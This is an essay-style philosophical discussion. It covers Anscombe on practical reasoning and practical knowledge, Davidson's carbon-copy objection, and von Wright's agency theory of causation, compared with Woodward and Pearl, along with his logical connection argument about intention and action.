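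Anscombe insists that the cook's reasoning is not a proof, because its premises recommend noodles without ruling out rice. A proof would need a premise such as "Do everything that helps to avoid a car crash". But turning into the driveway on the left and abandoning the car there would help, and so would turning into the one on the right, so anyone who accepted the premise would have to do both. No sane person reasons from such a premise. Von Wright and Anscombe later disagreed about whether stricter premises could bind an agent to act.

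The cook's reasoning doesn't include the premise "I want to feed the guests", and Anscombe thinks it shouldn't (§35). She describes a case in which a want is a premise. A man reasons that a psychiatrist can help people who want to kill their parents, that he wants to kill his, and that he should therefore see a psychiatrist. He takes this desire into account as a fact about himself, as he might a fever. He reasons because he wants to be rid of the desire, and that second want isn't among his premises. Hempel and Oppenheim put an agent's wants among the conditions from which an observer deduces the action. On Anscombe's view, an observer who does this is reasoning about the cook, not setting out the cook's own reasoning.

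The cook needn't go through these steps before acting, and Anscombe thinks it would usually be absurd to set them out in full (§42). The steps are meant to show the order of means and ends in the action. A series of "Why?" questions reveals the same order, but starts from the action rather than from what the agent wants. Not every intentional action involves such reasoning. There is something to work out only when what the agent wants is at some distance from what the agent is doing now (§41), which isn't the case for someone who hums a tune for fun.

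### Where the questions stop

If someone says "I want a saucer of mud", we ask what for. If the answer is "Nothing, I just want it", we still don't understand why they want it (§37). We might ask whether the mud is a symbol of something, whether there is anything delightful about it, or whether the person just wants to have something of their own. A "yes" to any of these would give what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, which tells us what seems desirable about the thing to the person who wants it. Once we have one, the question "What for?" has no further use. If the mud is a pleasure to handle, for example, it makes no sense to ask what the pleasure is for.

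An agent's final answer to "Why?" needn't be one that anybody else would accept. In §38, Anscombe imagines some Nazis who are certain to be killed soon. One of them sets up a mortar to kill a group of Jewish children, and when asked why, he finally says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Nobody can go on to ask what doing the befitting thing is for, though we can still condemn him and attack his idea of what is fitting. Nor does a desirability characterisation compel anyone to want the thing (§39). There are many kinds of good, and people can recognise one without pursuing it.

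Anscombe compares the relation between wanting and good to the relation between judging and truth (§40). To judge something is to take it to be true, though people often judge falsely. Similarly, to want something is to see it as good in some respect, though it often turns out to be bad. An obvious objection is that a smoker can find cigarettes disgusting and still want one. Anscombe could reply that the smoker expects relief, which is a kind of good. This deals with most cravings, but the more things count as good, the fewer wants are ruled out by requiring that people see some good in what they want. The requirement then limits how we can explain an action more than it limits what people can want, because an end explains an action only if others can see what there was to want in it.

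### The cause of what it understands

Anscombe returns to practical knowledge in §45 with a man who directs the construction of a building he can't see. He gets no reports and only gives orders, so he has to settle every detail in the right sequence. If the builders obey him, he knows what they are building because they are following his instructions. Anscombe concedes that this would take superhuman imagination and that real directors use their senses all the time. Still, agents who have worked out how to achieve an end are in a similar position with their own actions. They know why they are taking each step because they are taking it for that reason.

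Anscombe sums this up in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas: practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Speculative knowledge, such as the detective's, is derived from the things known. Schwenkler explains that Aquinas was writing about God, whose knowledge is not learned from the world but causes it to exist. Aquinas compares God to an architect, whose knowledge of a house comes before the house and sets the standard for it. Other people get their knowledge from the house once it is built.

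If "cause" here means formal cause, an agent's knowledge makes her movements one action rather than another. In Schwenkler's example, a woman called Vashti is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Someone else could make exactly the same movements while making an omelette, or lunch. Vashti's movements are parts of making a soufflé because that is how she understands them. Newstead and Campbell also read Anscombe this way, and Anscombe's text supports this reading well, since she writes that without practical knowledge, what happens would not count as the execution of an intention.

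Teichman thinks Anscombe meant an efficient cause as well. Anscombe knew Aristotle's four causes, yet she didn't write "formal" in this passage, and the other causes she discusses in the book, such as the face at the window, are efficient. She also says that practical knowledge is more than a necessary condition for producing results, which would be odd if it produced nothing.

Schwenkler has a better argument than these points about wording. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that think "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them. Even if every thought were correct, the leaves would not be acting, because their thoughts would make no difference to where they went. Practical knowledge must therefore guide the movements as well as give them their form. If the shopper realises that the packet in his hand is margarine, he puts it back and looks for butter. If he had picked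 it up only to see what it was, he would just correct his belief about it.

The choice between these readings matters for any causal treatment of action. Guidance is efficient causation, and a causal model can represent it. If we intervene on the shopper's belief about what he is holding, we change what he does next. The belief also depends on what his hand has just done, so the model needs separate variables for successive moments to avoid a cycle. Teichman's version is harder to model because he thinks practical knowledge causes the action directly and concurrently, without any prior event, so there are no two separate events to join with an arrow.

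On the formal reading, an arrow from Vashti's knowledge to her movements would misrepresent how the two are related. If her understanding had been different, she would have been doing something else, even if every movement had stayed the same. A model with variables only for the movements and their effects would represent both cases identically. Schwenkler accepts both formal causation and guidance, so on his view a causal model can represent how practical knowledge guides an action, but representing that guidance isn't enough to represent what makes the movements one action.

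### Ten carbon copies

All of this assumes that people know what they are intentionally doing, and Davidson denied that they always do. He imagined a man pressing hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. But if he is producing ten legible copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing it intentionally. Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, pairs this with another of Davidson's examples, in which a man makes a will to provide for his children and doubts until his death whether it will work.

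The copier does know what he is trying to do, as some defenders of Anscombe might reply, and he also knows that he is writing. Davidson accepted this much, since he held that agents always know what they are doing under some description. But Anscombe needs more, because if the copier knows without observation only what he is trying to do, and has to look at the bottom sheet to learn what he is doing, then there are two objects of knowledge, a view she rejected in §29.

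A more promising reply is that the copier's case isn't a central one. Anscombe admits that people often fail to get what they ultimately want, but she says it must be rare for someone's performance "in its more immediate descriptions" to differ from what they suppose (§48). "Writing" is an immediate description of what the copier is doing, and "making ten copies" is a more remote one. Newstead adds that if people were usually wrong about what they were doing, we couldn't identify their intentions at all. This is a good defence of the claim that agents normally know what they are doing, but it doesn't show that they always do, which a single genuine exception would refute.

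Even so, the copier is quite unlike the man who had no idea that he was sawing Smith's plank. Asked why he is making ten copies, he'll say something like "I hope I am, because ten people need one," not "I didn't know I was." The question "Why?" still applies to him, so Anscombe's test for intentional action gives the right result even if he lacks knowledge. In §28 she explains that the knowledge she means is what people deny having when they exclaim, "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it!" The copier has this thin kind of knowledge, which falls well short of knowing what is happening at the bottom of the stack.

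Michael Thompson and Will Small give a more detailed reply based on the difference between "is doing" and "has done". Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, explains that a driver can truly say "I am driving to your house" even if he has just taken a wrong turn, and even if an accident stops him from ever arriving. Similarly, an ordinary copier checks the stack after writing, and if the last few sheets are blank, he removes the good copies and writes on the rest. He is making ten copies all along, and he knows it, even if his first attempt reaches only the sixth sheet. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, considers another objection more powerful than Davidson's: while someone is acting, there is not yet a fact about whether they will succeed. The distinction answers this too, because "He is making ten copies" can be true before any such fact exists.

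If the copier gets only one attempt, however, Thompson and Small accept that he doesn't know he is making ten copies. They say that if he succeeds, he doesn't do it intentionally either, just as nobody wins a lottery intentionally. Kirley replies that they have confused luck with surprise. If you pick a number from one to six, roll a die and lose only if your number comes up, you would expect to win, but winning would still be luck. A nervous dancer who has mastered a difficult move in practice may expect to get it wrong on stage, but if she gets it right, she does so intentionally, because she knows how to do it. Kirley seems right that a skilled copier is more like the dancer than the gambler. The reply from "is doing" therefore works only for a copier who can try again.

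Stathopoulos tries to undermine Davidson's argument more generally. He classes making ten copies with what he calls achievements, such as winning a race, which someone is doing only if they will end up having done it. He suggests that nobody does such things intentionally. A runner intentionally takes part in the race, and may then turn out to have won it. Alternatively, those who do such things intentionally may always know that they will succeed. This second suggestion is hard to accept, because Davidson's copier seems coherent even though he has no confidence that he will succeed. Excluding achievements from intentional action would save Anscombe's thesis, but we could no longer say that a father intentionally provided for his children by making a will.

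Kirley also reports an objection by Piñeros Glasscock that doesn't depend on our intuitions about odd cases. Suppose a crack in the pipe slowly widens while the man pumps, until no more water reaches the cistern. Just before the water stops, he correctly believes that he is filling the cistern. But he will believe the same thing an instant later, when it is false, and he can't tell the two moments apart. A belief with so little margin for error doesn't seem to be knowledge. Beddor and Pavese argue that some requirement of knowledge can survive this objection, and Kirley regards the matter as unsettled.

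Schwenkler gives up the claims that agents always know what they are intentionally doing and that such knowledge never rests on observation. Suppose the man at the pump has heard that the pipe often breaks, and has a device showing how much poison is in the cistern. He knows that he is poisoning the water supply because he sees the level rising. Anscombe would say that he has two kinds of knowledge, practical knowledge of what he is doing and speculative knowledge of what is happening to the water (§48). But this man can't know that he is filling the cistern unless he knows that water is reaching it. For Schwenkler, what the man learns from the device is still practical knowledge, because he uses it to guide his action. If the level stopped rising, he would look for the leak.

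In easier cases, Schwenkler allows that people may know what they are doing simply because they have chosen to do it, provided they know enough about their circumstances. For example, I can say without looking that I am opening the window, because I know that this window opens when I push it. This is close to the causalist explanation, on which I may trust my intentions because they reliably lead to the actions I intend. The remaining difference is that Schwenkler thinks my understanding of what I am doing is also part of what makes my movements the action of opening a window.

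## How does von Wright define causes by means of action?

Causalists say that intentions cause actions. Von Wright first disagrees with them about what "cause" means. In the second chapter of *Explanation and Understanding*, he argues that people understand what causes are only because they can act. If he is right, nobody can explain what an action is by saying it has a certain kind of cause, because the idea of a cause already depends on the idea of action.

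### States, histories and systems

Von Wright starts from a simple world made up of elementary states, such as the sun shining or a door being open. At any moment, each state either holds or doesn't, independently of the others, so a world with n elementary states has 2^n possible total states. Time passes in steps, and a history is a sequence of total states, so there are 2^(mn) conceivable histories over m moments.

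Von Wright took this picture from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, and says he doesn't know whether the real world is like it. Dereko (2015), in *Von Wright'ta Açıklama ve Anlama*, objects that nobody observes the world standing still in one state, since each state runs into the next. This would not have troubled von Wright, because he left open whether time is continuous and used the steps only as a simplification.

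Take two elementary states: the window is open (or shut), and the room is cool (or warm). This gives four total states and 64 conceivable histories over three moments. On a cold day with the heating on, perhaps only two of the 64 can happen:

- shut and warm → open and warm → open and cool
- shut and warm → shut and warm → shut and warm

Both histories begin in the same state, so they form a tree that branches once. Von Wright draws the actual history along the top of such a tree, with the unrealised possibilities underneath. He measures how free the world is at each step. If k total states can come next, the world's freedom is (k − 1)/(2^n − 1), which is 0 when only one state can come next and 1 when any state can. In this tree, the freedom is 1/3 at the first step and 0 at the second.

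He calls a tree like this a system. It has a set of elementary states, an initial state, a number of stages and a set of possible moves at each stage. In the example, an open window at the second stage is sufficient for a cool room at the third, because every branch with the open window leads to a cool room. It is also necessary, because no other branch does. These conditions hold only relative to a system. If the system started an hour earlier, when someone might still have switched on the air conditioning, the room could become cool with the window shut, so the open window would no longer be necessary.

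A system is closed if no state in it has an earlier sufficient condition outside the system. If a timer in the basement opens the window at noon, a system that includes the window but not the timer isn't closed.

The trees also give von Wright an answer to Hempel and Oppenheim, who thought that explanation and prediction have the same form. A sufficient condition explains why something had to happen, and we can use it to predict. A necessary condition explains only how something was possible, and we can use it to infer what must have happened before. Some explanations of the second kind sound purposive. For example, we say that runners breathe faster to keep their blood chemistry in balance. Von Wright calls this explanation quasi-teleological, because it would be false if physiologists found that faster breathing had no such effect. By contrast, "he ran in order to catch the train" can be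 true even if he would have missed the train however fast he ran.

### Why watching is not enough

Necessary and sufficient conditions alone don't tell us which of two things is the cause. If rain is sufficient for wet ground, then wet ground is necessary for rain, since it never rains without the ground getting wet. But wet ground doesn't produce rain. Von Wright doesn't identify the cause as whichever comes first, as many philosophers would, because he thinks that causes and effects might be simultaneous, and that an effect might even come before its cause.

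It is also hard to see how anyone could know that a system is closed. Suppose the timer in the basement opens the window at noon and also turns off the heating. Someone who only watches the room will see that it always gets cooler after the window opens, and may never find out that it cools because the heating is off.

Von Wright's solution is to interfere. I choose a time when, as far as I can tell from experience, the window is shut and will stay shut unless I open it. Then I open it and see whether the room cools. Nothing in the past can have been sufficient for the window to be open now, because an earlier sufficient condition could only have worked through an unbroken chain, and the chain is broken at the moment when the window was going to stay shut. On another occasion I leave the window shut and see whether the room cools anyway. If it does, something earlier may be responsible. The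 test therefore requires an agent who can both start a system that would not otherwise have started and refrain from starting it.

He admits that this never amounts to proof. Windows sometimes open by themselves, and people sometimes find that they can't do what they thought they could. But he points out that people could neither act nor experiment if such beliefs were not generally reliable.

A defender of regularities could reply that manipulation depends on causation, not the reverse, because if p is always followed by q, then q will also follow when we produce p. Von Wright thinks this begs the question. If nobody has ever produced p on an occasion when it would otherwise have been absent, then for all anyone knows the regularity is an accident. Calling it causal adds the claim that, on occasions when p was absent, q would have followed if p had been present. We cannot check this directly,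 because p was absent on those occasions. The closest we can come is to produce p when we are confident that it would not otherwise have occurred, and see whether q follows.

Von Wright therefore defines p as a cause of q if and only if we could bring about q by doing p, or could remove or prevent q by suppressing p. The first half covers sufficient conditions and the second half necessary ones. Raatikainen notes that the word "could" makes the definition counterfactual. R. G. Collingwood and Douglas Gasking had already defined causes in terms of what people can manipulate. But Popa argues in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation* that von Wright was the first of the three to connect the idea with scientific experiments.

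Von Wright's definition is meant to give causation a direction even when cause and effect are simultaneous. He imagines two buttons linked so that if I press either one, both go down at the same moment. When I press the left button, its going down causes the right one to go down, and when I press the right button, the causation runs the other way. But he then doubts this, because if a stone falls on the left button, it seems more natural to say that the impact causes both buttons to go down, and the same may be true of the pressure of my finger. He ends up unsure whether simultaneous causation ever really occurs.

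### Results, consequences and letting things happen

If I open a window, I may cool the room and give somebody a cold. Von Wright calls the window's being open the result of my action, and the cooler room and the cold its consequences. The open window causes the consequences, given suitable circumstances, such as colder air outside. But he calls it "a bad mistake" to think of an action as the cause of its result. The result is part of the action, because I haven't opened the window if it hasn't opened.

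Which change counts as the result depends on what we say the agent did. If I turned the handle, the result is the handle's new position, and the open window is a consequence. Similarly, the movement of the pump in Anscombe's example is a consequence of the man's moving his arm, but the result of his operating the pump. Such a series of actions has to end in one that the agent doesn't do by doing something else, which von Wright calls a basic action. I turn the handle by turning my hand, but I don't turn my hand by contracting certain muscles, since I don't know which muscles they are.

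The same state can also be the outcome of quite different conduct. In each of these cases the window ends up open:

- It was shut and would have stayed shut, and she opened it.
- It was open and would have blown shut, and she held it.
- It was open and would have stayed open, and she left it alone.
- It was shut and about to swing open, and she let it.

In the first two cases she makes something happen or prevents a change, and in the last two she lets things take their course. We can tell the cases apart only if we know what would have happened without her, and a film of the window wouldn't show that. Anscombe's question about lowering one's arm at exactly the speed at which it would have dropped raises the same difficulty.

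Von Wright thinks that every action involves a counterfactual, namely that the result would not have occurred if the agent hadn't acted. So if I push a window just as a timer opens it, I haven't really opened it. This may be too strict. If I open a window that a colleague would otherwise have opened at the same moment, surely I did open it. Von Wright could answer that we should ask what would have happened if nobody had interfered, but this wouldn't help if a gust of wind would otherwise have opened the window.

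### Causing what has already happened

Von Wright's definition has the odd consequence that, in a basic action, a bodily movement can cause an event that happened before it. Suppose a neurologist observing my brain has identified an event N that must occur there for my arm to go up. I tell her that I can make N happen, and I raise my arm. She sees N occur a fraction of a second before my arm goes up. I brought about N by raising my arm, so by von Wright's definition the rising of my arm caused N, even though N happened first.

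Von Wright denies that my decision caused N, because I could have decided to raise my arm and then not raised it, and N would not have occurred. Appealing to the decision therefore does not restore the usual order of cause before effect. The neurologist, however, can produce N with an electrode and make my arm go up, so causation can also run in the ordinary direction. He thinks that she and I start two different closed systems, and that neither of us can do so while the other keeps interfering. If she stimulates my brain all day, I can no longer be confident that my arm will stay down unless I raise it. He adds that the backward effect is very short and never reaches further back than the state that I set out to change.

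The argument is hard to accept. My raising my arm is good evidence that N has occurred, just as high ice-cream sales are good evidence of hot weather, but this doesn't mean the arm's going up produced N. If someone else lifts my arm, it goes up without N. The reply about decisions is also weak. It shows that a decision isn't sufficient for N, but von Wright allows that a cause may be sufficient only in the right circumstances. In 1989 he called this part of the book "defective and unconvincing" and withdrew the argument.

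### Is "doing" already a causal word?

Critics have often complained that the definition is circular. "Doing p" seems to mean causing p, in which case von Wright has said only that p causes q if we could cause q by causing p. Von Wright replies, as Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*, that the link between an action and its result is logical, so doing p is not causing p and the definition uses no causal notion.

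This is only partly convincing. "She opened the window" implies that the window opened. But we can describe the same action as pushing the frame, which doesn't imply it, and "her pushing the frame caused the window to open" looks like an ordinary causal claim. Von Wright can say that under this description the open window is a consequence, and that the chain starts with a basic action, one she doesn't do by doing something else. But then he has to take basic actions for granted, without explaining how raising an arm differs from an arm's going up. He was willing to do this. He thought no proof could settle whether action or causation is the more basic concept, and he admitted there are weighty arguments that nobody can understand action without already understanding causation.

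Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended a similar theory in 1993, but answered the charge of circularity differently. Price (2014) explains in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* that they compared causation to colour. On one familiar theory, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in normal conditions. This isn't circular, because children can learn what "looks red" means from samples, before they have any concept of colour. Similarly, everyone knows from an early age what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another. Menzies and Price thought people could get the idea of bringing something about directly from this experience.

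Woodward objected that people don't derive their causal concepts from experience alone, since much of what they learn consists of practical skills. Price replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in this practical sense, as when a school advertises for someone with teaching experience and wants a person who has taught rather than just watched others teach.

Price now prefers to give up analysing the concept of cause and instead explain how creatures like us came to think in causal terms. A theorist can use causal language to describe what early humans did, as long as those humans didn't need it to do those things. This avoids the circle but changes the subject, because an account of where our causal concepts came from gives us no reason to think that actions lack causes.

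### Volcanoes and galaxies

Von Wright says that causes operate throughout the universe, including in places and times that no human being can reach, even though his definition mentions what "we" could do. He claims that we can't think of something as a cause without thinking of it as something that an agent might do.

Von Wright still has to say what a causal claim means when nobody could produce the cause. His example is the eruption of Vesuvius, which destroyed Pompeii. People can't make volcanoes erupt, but he thinks we can break the eruption down into smaller events of kinds we can produce, such as a stone falling from a great height onto someone's head and killing him, or a roof collapsing under too much weight.

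Woodward objects that this won't work for galaxies that attract each other. We could say that their attraction is similar to that of a dropped stone and the earth. But the natural way to explain the similarity is that the same law of gravitation applies to both, which explains it in terms of causes without referring to action.

Popa thinks Woodward has picked the wrong passage. Von Wright also says that calling p a cause of q when we can't interfere with p means assuming that, if we could produce p, we could bring about q by doing so. In his later book *Causality and Determinism*, he adds that such a statement is true or false whether or not anyone ever becomes able to produce p. This account doesn't need a comparison with falling stones, and Popa concludes that von Wright is closer to Woodward than to Menzies and Price.

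This is a fair reading of von Wright, and it makes his position more plausible, but it gives action a smaller role. If it is true that we would disturb one galaxy by moving another, presumably something about the galaxies makes it true. Popa concedes that von Wright never explains what makes such counterfactuals true, though she thinks Woodward has a similar problem. Price, by contrast, accepts some dependence on humans. He and Menzies thought this was no worse a problem for causes than for colours, and he still holds that this element of subjectivity, properly described, survives Woodward's criticisms.

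### Interventions that need no agent

Woodward keeps the link between causes and manipulation but removes the agent. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he defines causes by what would change under an intervention, and he defines an intervention by its place among other causes. Suppose we want to know whether opening the window cools the room. Whatever opens the window counts as an intervention if it meets four conditions:

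- It alone determines whether the window is open, so the timer no longer has any influence on it.
- It doesn't cool the room in some other way, for instance by knocking over the heater.
- It doesn't itself depend on anything that cools the room in some other way.
- It leaves the other causes of the room's temperature, such as the heating, as they were.

None of the four conditions requires a person, and a falling branch that knocks the window open could meet them all. A free human action might still fail one of them. If I like to open the window when I hear the timer click, I do so freely, but the timer also turns off the heating, so my action fails the third condition. Woodward concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that free action can't play the central part that earlier theories gave it.

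The conditions also deal with the raised arm. When I raise my arm in the normal way, N causes it to rise. I haven't disconnected the arm from its usual causes, so I haven't intervened on its position in Woodward's sense. If someone else lifts my arm, they have intervened, but N doesn't occur, so the arm's rising is not a cause of N. So in a model detailed enough to include the agent's brain, an ordinary bodily action isn't an intervention on the agent's own body.

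Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms, so he can't use the definition to reduce causation to something else. According to a later version of the same entry, von Wright, Menzies and Price had hoped to do that by starting from a notion of manipulation that isn't itself causal. Woodward's definition is still informative, because we need to know about timers and heaters to find out whether the window cools the room, but we don't need to know the answer already.

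### What Pearl's do() keeps of doing

Pearl's do(window = open) cuts the window off from the timer. Popa sees the same idea in von Wright's remark that an agent's interference interrupts any chain of earlier sufficient conditions. In both cases, whatever happens next can't be due to the window's usual causes. The window is also open by definition after do(window = open), just as it must be open if somebody has opened it. So a failed attempt counts neither as doing p in von Wright's sense nor as do(p).

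However, Pearl's operation leaves out much of what von Wright meant by action. It doesn't require that anyone be able to open the window, or that the window would otherwise have stayed shut. A modeller can apply do(window = open) at noon, when the timer was going to open the window anyway, whereas von Wright would say that someone who pushed it then had not opened it. Von Wright also counts holding back as something agents do, and his test for causes depends on it, but a modeller represents it by leaving the equations unchanged, just as if there were no agent.

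The historical relation between the two is less clear. Woodward's account of interventions draws on the formal work of Pearl and of Peter Spirtes and his collaborators. *On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation* disputes the usual view that Collingwood, Gasking and von Wright were the forefathers of today's theories, and argues that this view confuses questions about what causation is with questions about how we find out about it. Von Wright anticipated an important feature of the later models, but that doesn't show that he influenced them.

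### Can causes then explain action?

Suppose a causalist says that I raise my arm when my intention causes it to go up. By von Wright's definition, this means that someone could make my arm go up by producing the intention. But producing an intention is an action, so the causalist has used the idea of action to explain what action is.

Von Wright also argues that to claim a system is closed, we have to think of a possible agent outside it who could set it going. We can always enlarge the system to include whatever led this agent to act, but then we have to think of another agent outside the larger system. He describes this as a race between causation and action that action always wins, and he thinks it is a contradiction to suppose that causes could fully capture action.

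The argument establishes less than this, because the agents outside the system only have to be possible. The regress therefore doesn't show that any actual action lacks a cause. The causalist can also appeal to von Wright's own distinction between concepts and things. Perhaps nobody could have the concept of a cause without being an agent, but actions might still be events with causes, as the eruption of Vesuvius was. And if Woodward is right that interventions need no agent, there is no circle. An arrow from an intention to an arm's movement then represents what would happen if something changed the intention, whether or not anybody did so.

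So von Wright's theory of causation doesn't by itself rule out a causal account of action. He also argues, without relying on that theory, that an intention and the action that carries it out are too closely connected logically to be cause and effect.

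## Is the link between intention and action logical, as von Wright argued?

Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. For example, there is no contradiction in supposing that a lit match won't set fire to paper. In the third chapter of *Explanation and Understanding*, von Wright calls a cause that meets this requirement a Humean cause, and asks whether an intention could be a Humean cause of the behaviour that carries it out. Causalists think it could, but von Wright sides with those he calls intentionalists, who think that intention and behaviour are logically connected.

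Intentionalism doesn't follow from the fact that we can't say which intention someone has without saying what it is an intention to do. Von Wright (1985), in *Of Human Freedom*, similarly remarks that there is no "mere" willing, because willing always has an object. But I can intend to open a window and never open it, so this connects the intention only with a description of the action, not with the action's taking place. As Hatziioannou (1997), in *The Role of Causes in Action Explanations*, points out, von Wright agreed that such a weak connection is compatible with causation. He looked for a stronger one in practical inference.

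### The schema and its repairs

Von Wright starts from a simple schema:

- A intends to bring about p.
- A thinks that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
- Therefore A sets himself to do a.

For example, a man intends to travel to Copenhagen at the weekend and thinks he can't go unless he reserves a seat, so he sets about reserving one. He may fail, since the booking office may be closed, but "sets himself to do" implies that he has begun to act.

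As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, and von Wright repairs the schema step by step. The word "unless" matters because if the man thinks that either a plane or a ship would get him to Copenhagen, the most that follows is that he will take one or the other. If he also wants to arrive quickly, a second inference leads to the plane. But von Wright thinks people don't need a reason for every choice. If the man simply picks the plane, his wish to reach Copenhagen explains why he took some means of transport, but nothing explains why he took that one.

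Another difficulty concerns people who think they can't do what is necessary. A hunter sees a goose overhead but has no cartridges. He would have to aim to hit it, yet he doesn't aim. Von Wright replies that the hunter may wish he could shoot the goose, or intend to fetch some cartridges and go after it, but he can't intend to shoot it now if he knows he can't. Von Wright admits that he is partly stipulating how to use the word "intend". On this usage, an intention includes a belief that one knows how to carry it out, so the first premise already describes a belief as well as a wish, rather than leaving all the beliefs to the second.

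Most of the remaining repairs concern time. The traveller needn't book today, and before the deadline he may change his plans or find out that he doesn't need a reservation. Von Wright therefore requires the intention and the belief to last until the deadline. The traveller may also get the date wrong, so the schema has to use the time when he thinks the deadline has come. Or he may lose track of time, although he would have said at any point, if asked, that he was going to Copenhagen. He hasn't given up his intention in that case, so the schema needs an exception for forgetting.

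Finally, he may break a leg or go to prison. If this happens early enough, he will probably change his plans. The premises then stop being true, and the inference, as von Wright puts it, dissolves. An exception is necessary only when something stops him at the last moment, or when it stopped him earlier without his noticing. The final version is roughly this:

- Until a deadline t′, A keeps the intention of bringing about p at time t.
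- Over the same period, A thinks that he will be unable to bring about p at t if he hasn't done a by t′.
- Therefore, by the time he thinks t′ has come, A sets himself to do a, unless he forgets about the time or something prevents him.

The last clause would make the schema empty if "something prevented him" could excuse any failure to act. Von Wright avoids this by counting only physical obstacles, which other people can check for. A threat of violence doesn't count, because someone who gives in to a threat intentionally refrains from acting.

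### Using the schema backwards

To explain an action, we use the schema in reverse. We start with the man reserving a seat, ask why he is doing it, and answer with his intention and his belief. The explanation can be correct even if the plane is half empty and he didn't need a reservation, as long as he thought he did.

Von Wright's premises mention only this man, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim would add a general premise about what people with such aims and beliefs do. He offers the schema to history and the social sciences as their counterpart to the covering-law model. But he also assumes that if the link between premises and conclusion were causal, it would depend on a general law. The schema would then be a covering-law explanation with its law left unstated, so his claim to have a rival model depends on showing that the link is logical.

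One of von Wright's examples is the outbreak of war in 1914. No law connects the shots at Sarajevo with a world war. The shots created a new situation, in which politicians could draw practical inferences that they had no basis for before, and their actions in turn changed the situation for others. A historian can reconstruct the sequence as a series of such inferences. Von Wright accepts that laws matter in history. For instance, when a technical invention makes new kinds of action possible, the connection involves laws of nature. He also accepts that the shots were a cause of the war, as long as this doesn't mean a Humean cause.

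### The argument from verification

Von Wright's version of the logical connection argument is about how anyone could find out that the premises or the conclusion of a practical inference are true. Its steps are as follows:

1. If intention and action were cause and effect, they would be logically independent. It would then be possible to verify the premises without the conclusion, and the conclusion without the premises.
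2. To verify the conclusion, we have to show more than that A's body moved and that a certain result came about. We have to show that A's behaviour was intentional under the description "doing a".
3. To show this, we have to establish what A was aiming at and what he thought he had to do, which means verifying the premises of a practical inference.
4. To verify premises of this kind, we have to rely on what A does and says.
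5. What A does and says is evidence of his aims only if we already take it to be intentional, which means accepting the conclusion of a practical inference.
6. So we can't verify the premises without the conclusion, or the conclusion without the premises.
7. So intention and action are not logically independent, and the intention isn't a Humean cause of the action.

Hatziioannou quotes an example from Frederick Stoutland that illustrates the second and third steps. Someone is making odd movements at a window, and we can't tell whether he is doing anything intentionally. Then we notice he is holding a glass cutter. We suppose he intends to get into the house and thinks he must cut a hole in the window to do so, and we can now see his movements as cutting a hole. If he fails to cut one, we rely even more on his aims to understand what he was doing, because there is no hole to show it.

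For the fourth and fifth steps, von Wright imagines a man who has fallen into a river and is shouting for help. We naturally assume that he wants to get out, but he may be safe and only pretending. We could appeal to what people in rivers generally want, but we know this only because we have interpreted other people's behaviour in the same way. We could also ask the man, and he might reply that he is shouting in order to be rescued. But his reply is also behaviour. To rely on it, we have to assume that he means what these words usually mean and is answering honestly, so we need a further practical inference to explain why he gave it.

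Von Wright considers whether an agent can verify his own intention directly. His example is a man pressing a doorbell who knows, without watching or reflecting on himself, that he means to ring it. Von Wright replies that this immediate knowledge is the intentionality of the man's behaviour, not evidence from which he learns of his intention. This is close to Anscombe's view that agents know what they are doing without observation, although von Wright uses the point for a different purpose. He concludes that intentionality isn't something behind the behaviour and, with some hesitation, describes it as the behaviour's "place in a story about the agent".

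The examples don't support step 6, though they are persuasive. We can often see that a woman is opening a window intentionally without knowing whether she wants to cool the room or call to a friend. So verifying that she acted intentionally differs from verifying the further intention with which she acted, and von Wright's first premise is about the further intention. Von Wright also moves too quickly from intentions in general to one particular intention. Even if nobody could discover what people intend without relying on some of their intentional behaviour, I can discover that the traveller intends to go to Copenhagen from his letters and his half-packed suitcase, before he has done anything about a reservation. Von Wright himself allows that the premises we verify needn't belong to the inference we started with. In that case, he has shown that ascriptions of intention depend on one another,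 but not that this particular intention depends on this particular action.

Von Wright could close the gap by insisting that nothing short of the booking would conclusively prove that the traveller intended to go. But, as Hatziioannou reports, Rex Martin and Raimo Tuomela objected that this makes the argument circular. The action could be the decisive test of the intention only if the two were already logically connected, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Tuomela also questioned the first step, because two statements in a scientific theory can be logically independent even if scientists can't test either without assuming the other. J. L. Mackie made the related point that two things may be able to exist separately even if they are hard to verify separately.

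### The assassin who does nothing

Von Wright tests his argument with the case of a man who has resolved to shoot a tyrant. The man stands in front of the tyrant, pointing a loaded revolver at him, and knows that the moment has come, but nothing happens. Doctors examine him and find no sign that he was paralysed. He denies that he gave up his intention or came to think that shooting was unnecessary.

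Our only ground for insisting that he is lying, or that he must have changed his mind without realising it, would be that he didn't shoot. We would then be using the schema as a standard for interpreting the case, so we could no longer use the case to test the schema. Von Wright says that logic doesn't compel us to do this, and that insisting on it would be "dogmatism". If the case is conceivable, the premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the premises don't entail the conclusion.

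The example also counts against step 6 of his argument. We can describe the assassin as still intending to shoot only because we have evidence of his intention apart from the shooting, such as how he points the revolver and what he says afterwards. If this evidence is good enough to make the case conceivable, we can verify the premises without the conclusion.

Von Wright still tried to keep a restricted logical connection. In every ordinary case, he says, there is some behaviour for us to interpret, whereas the assassin gives us none at the crucial moment. Once someone has acted and we explain the action by the premises, the action follows from them necessarily, though we can see this necessity only "ex post actu", after the deed. On this view, the schema can explain an action conclusively without guaranteeing a prediction.

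Norman Malcolm objected that timing can't make this difference, because the premises can't begin to entail the conclusion when the man pulls the trigger. If "after the deed" means that we add the deed to the premises, the conclusion follows, but only because we have assumed it. This objection seems decisive, and von Wright more or less accepted it. In his reply to Malcolm, he called the idea of necessity after the deed "obscure".

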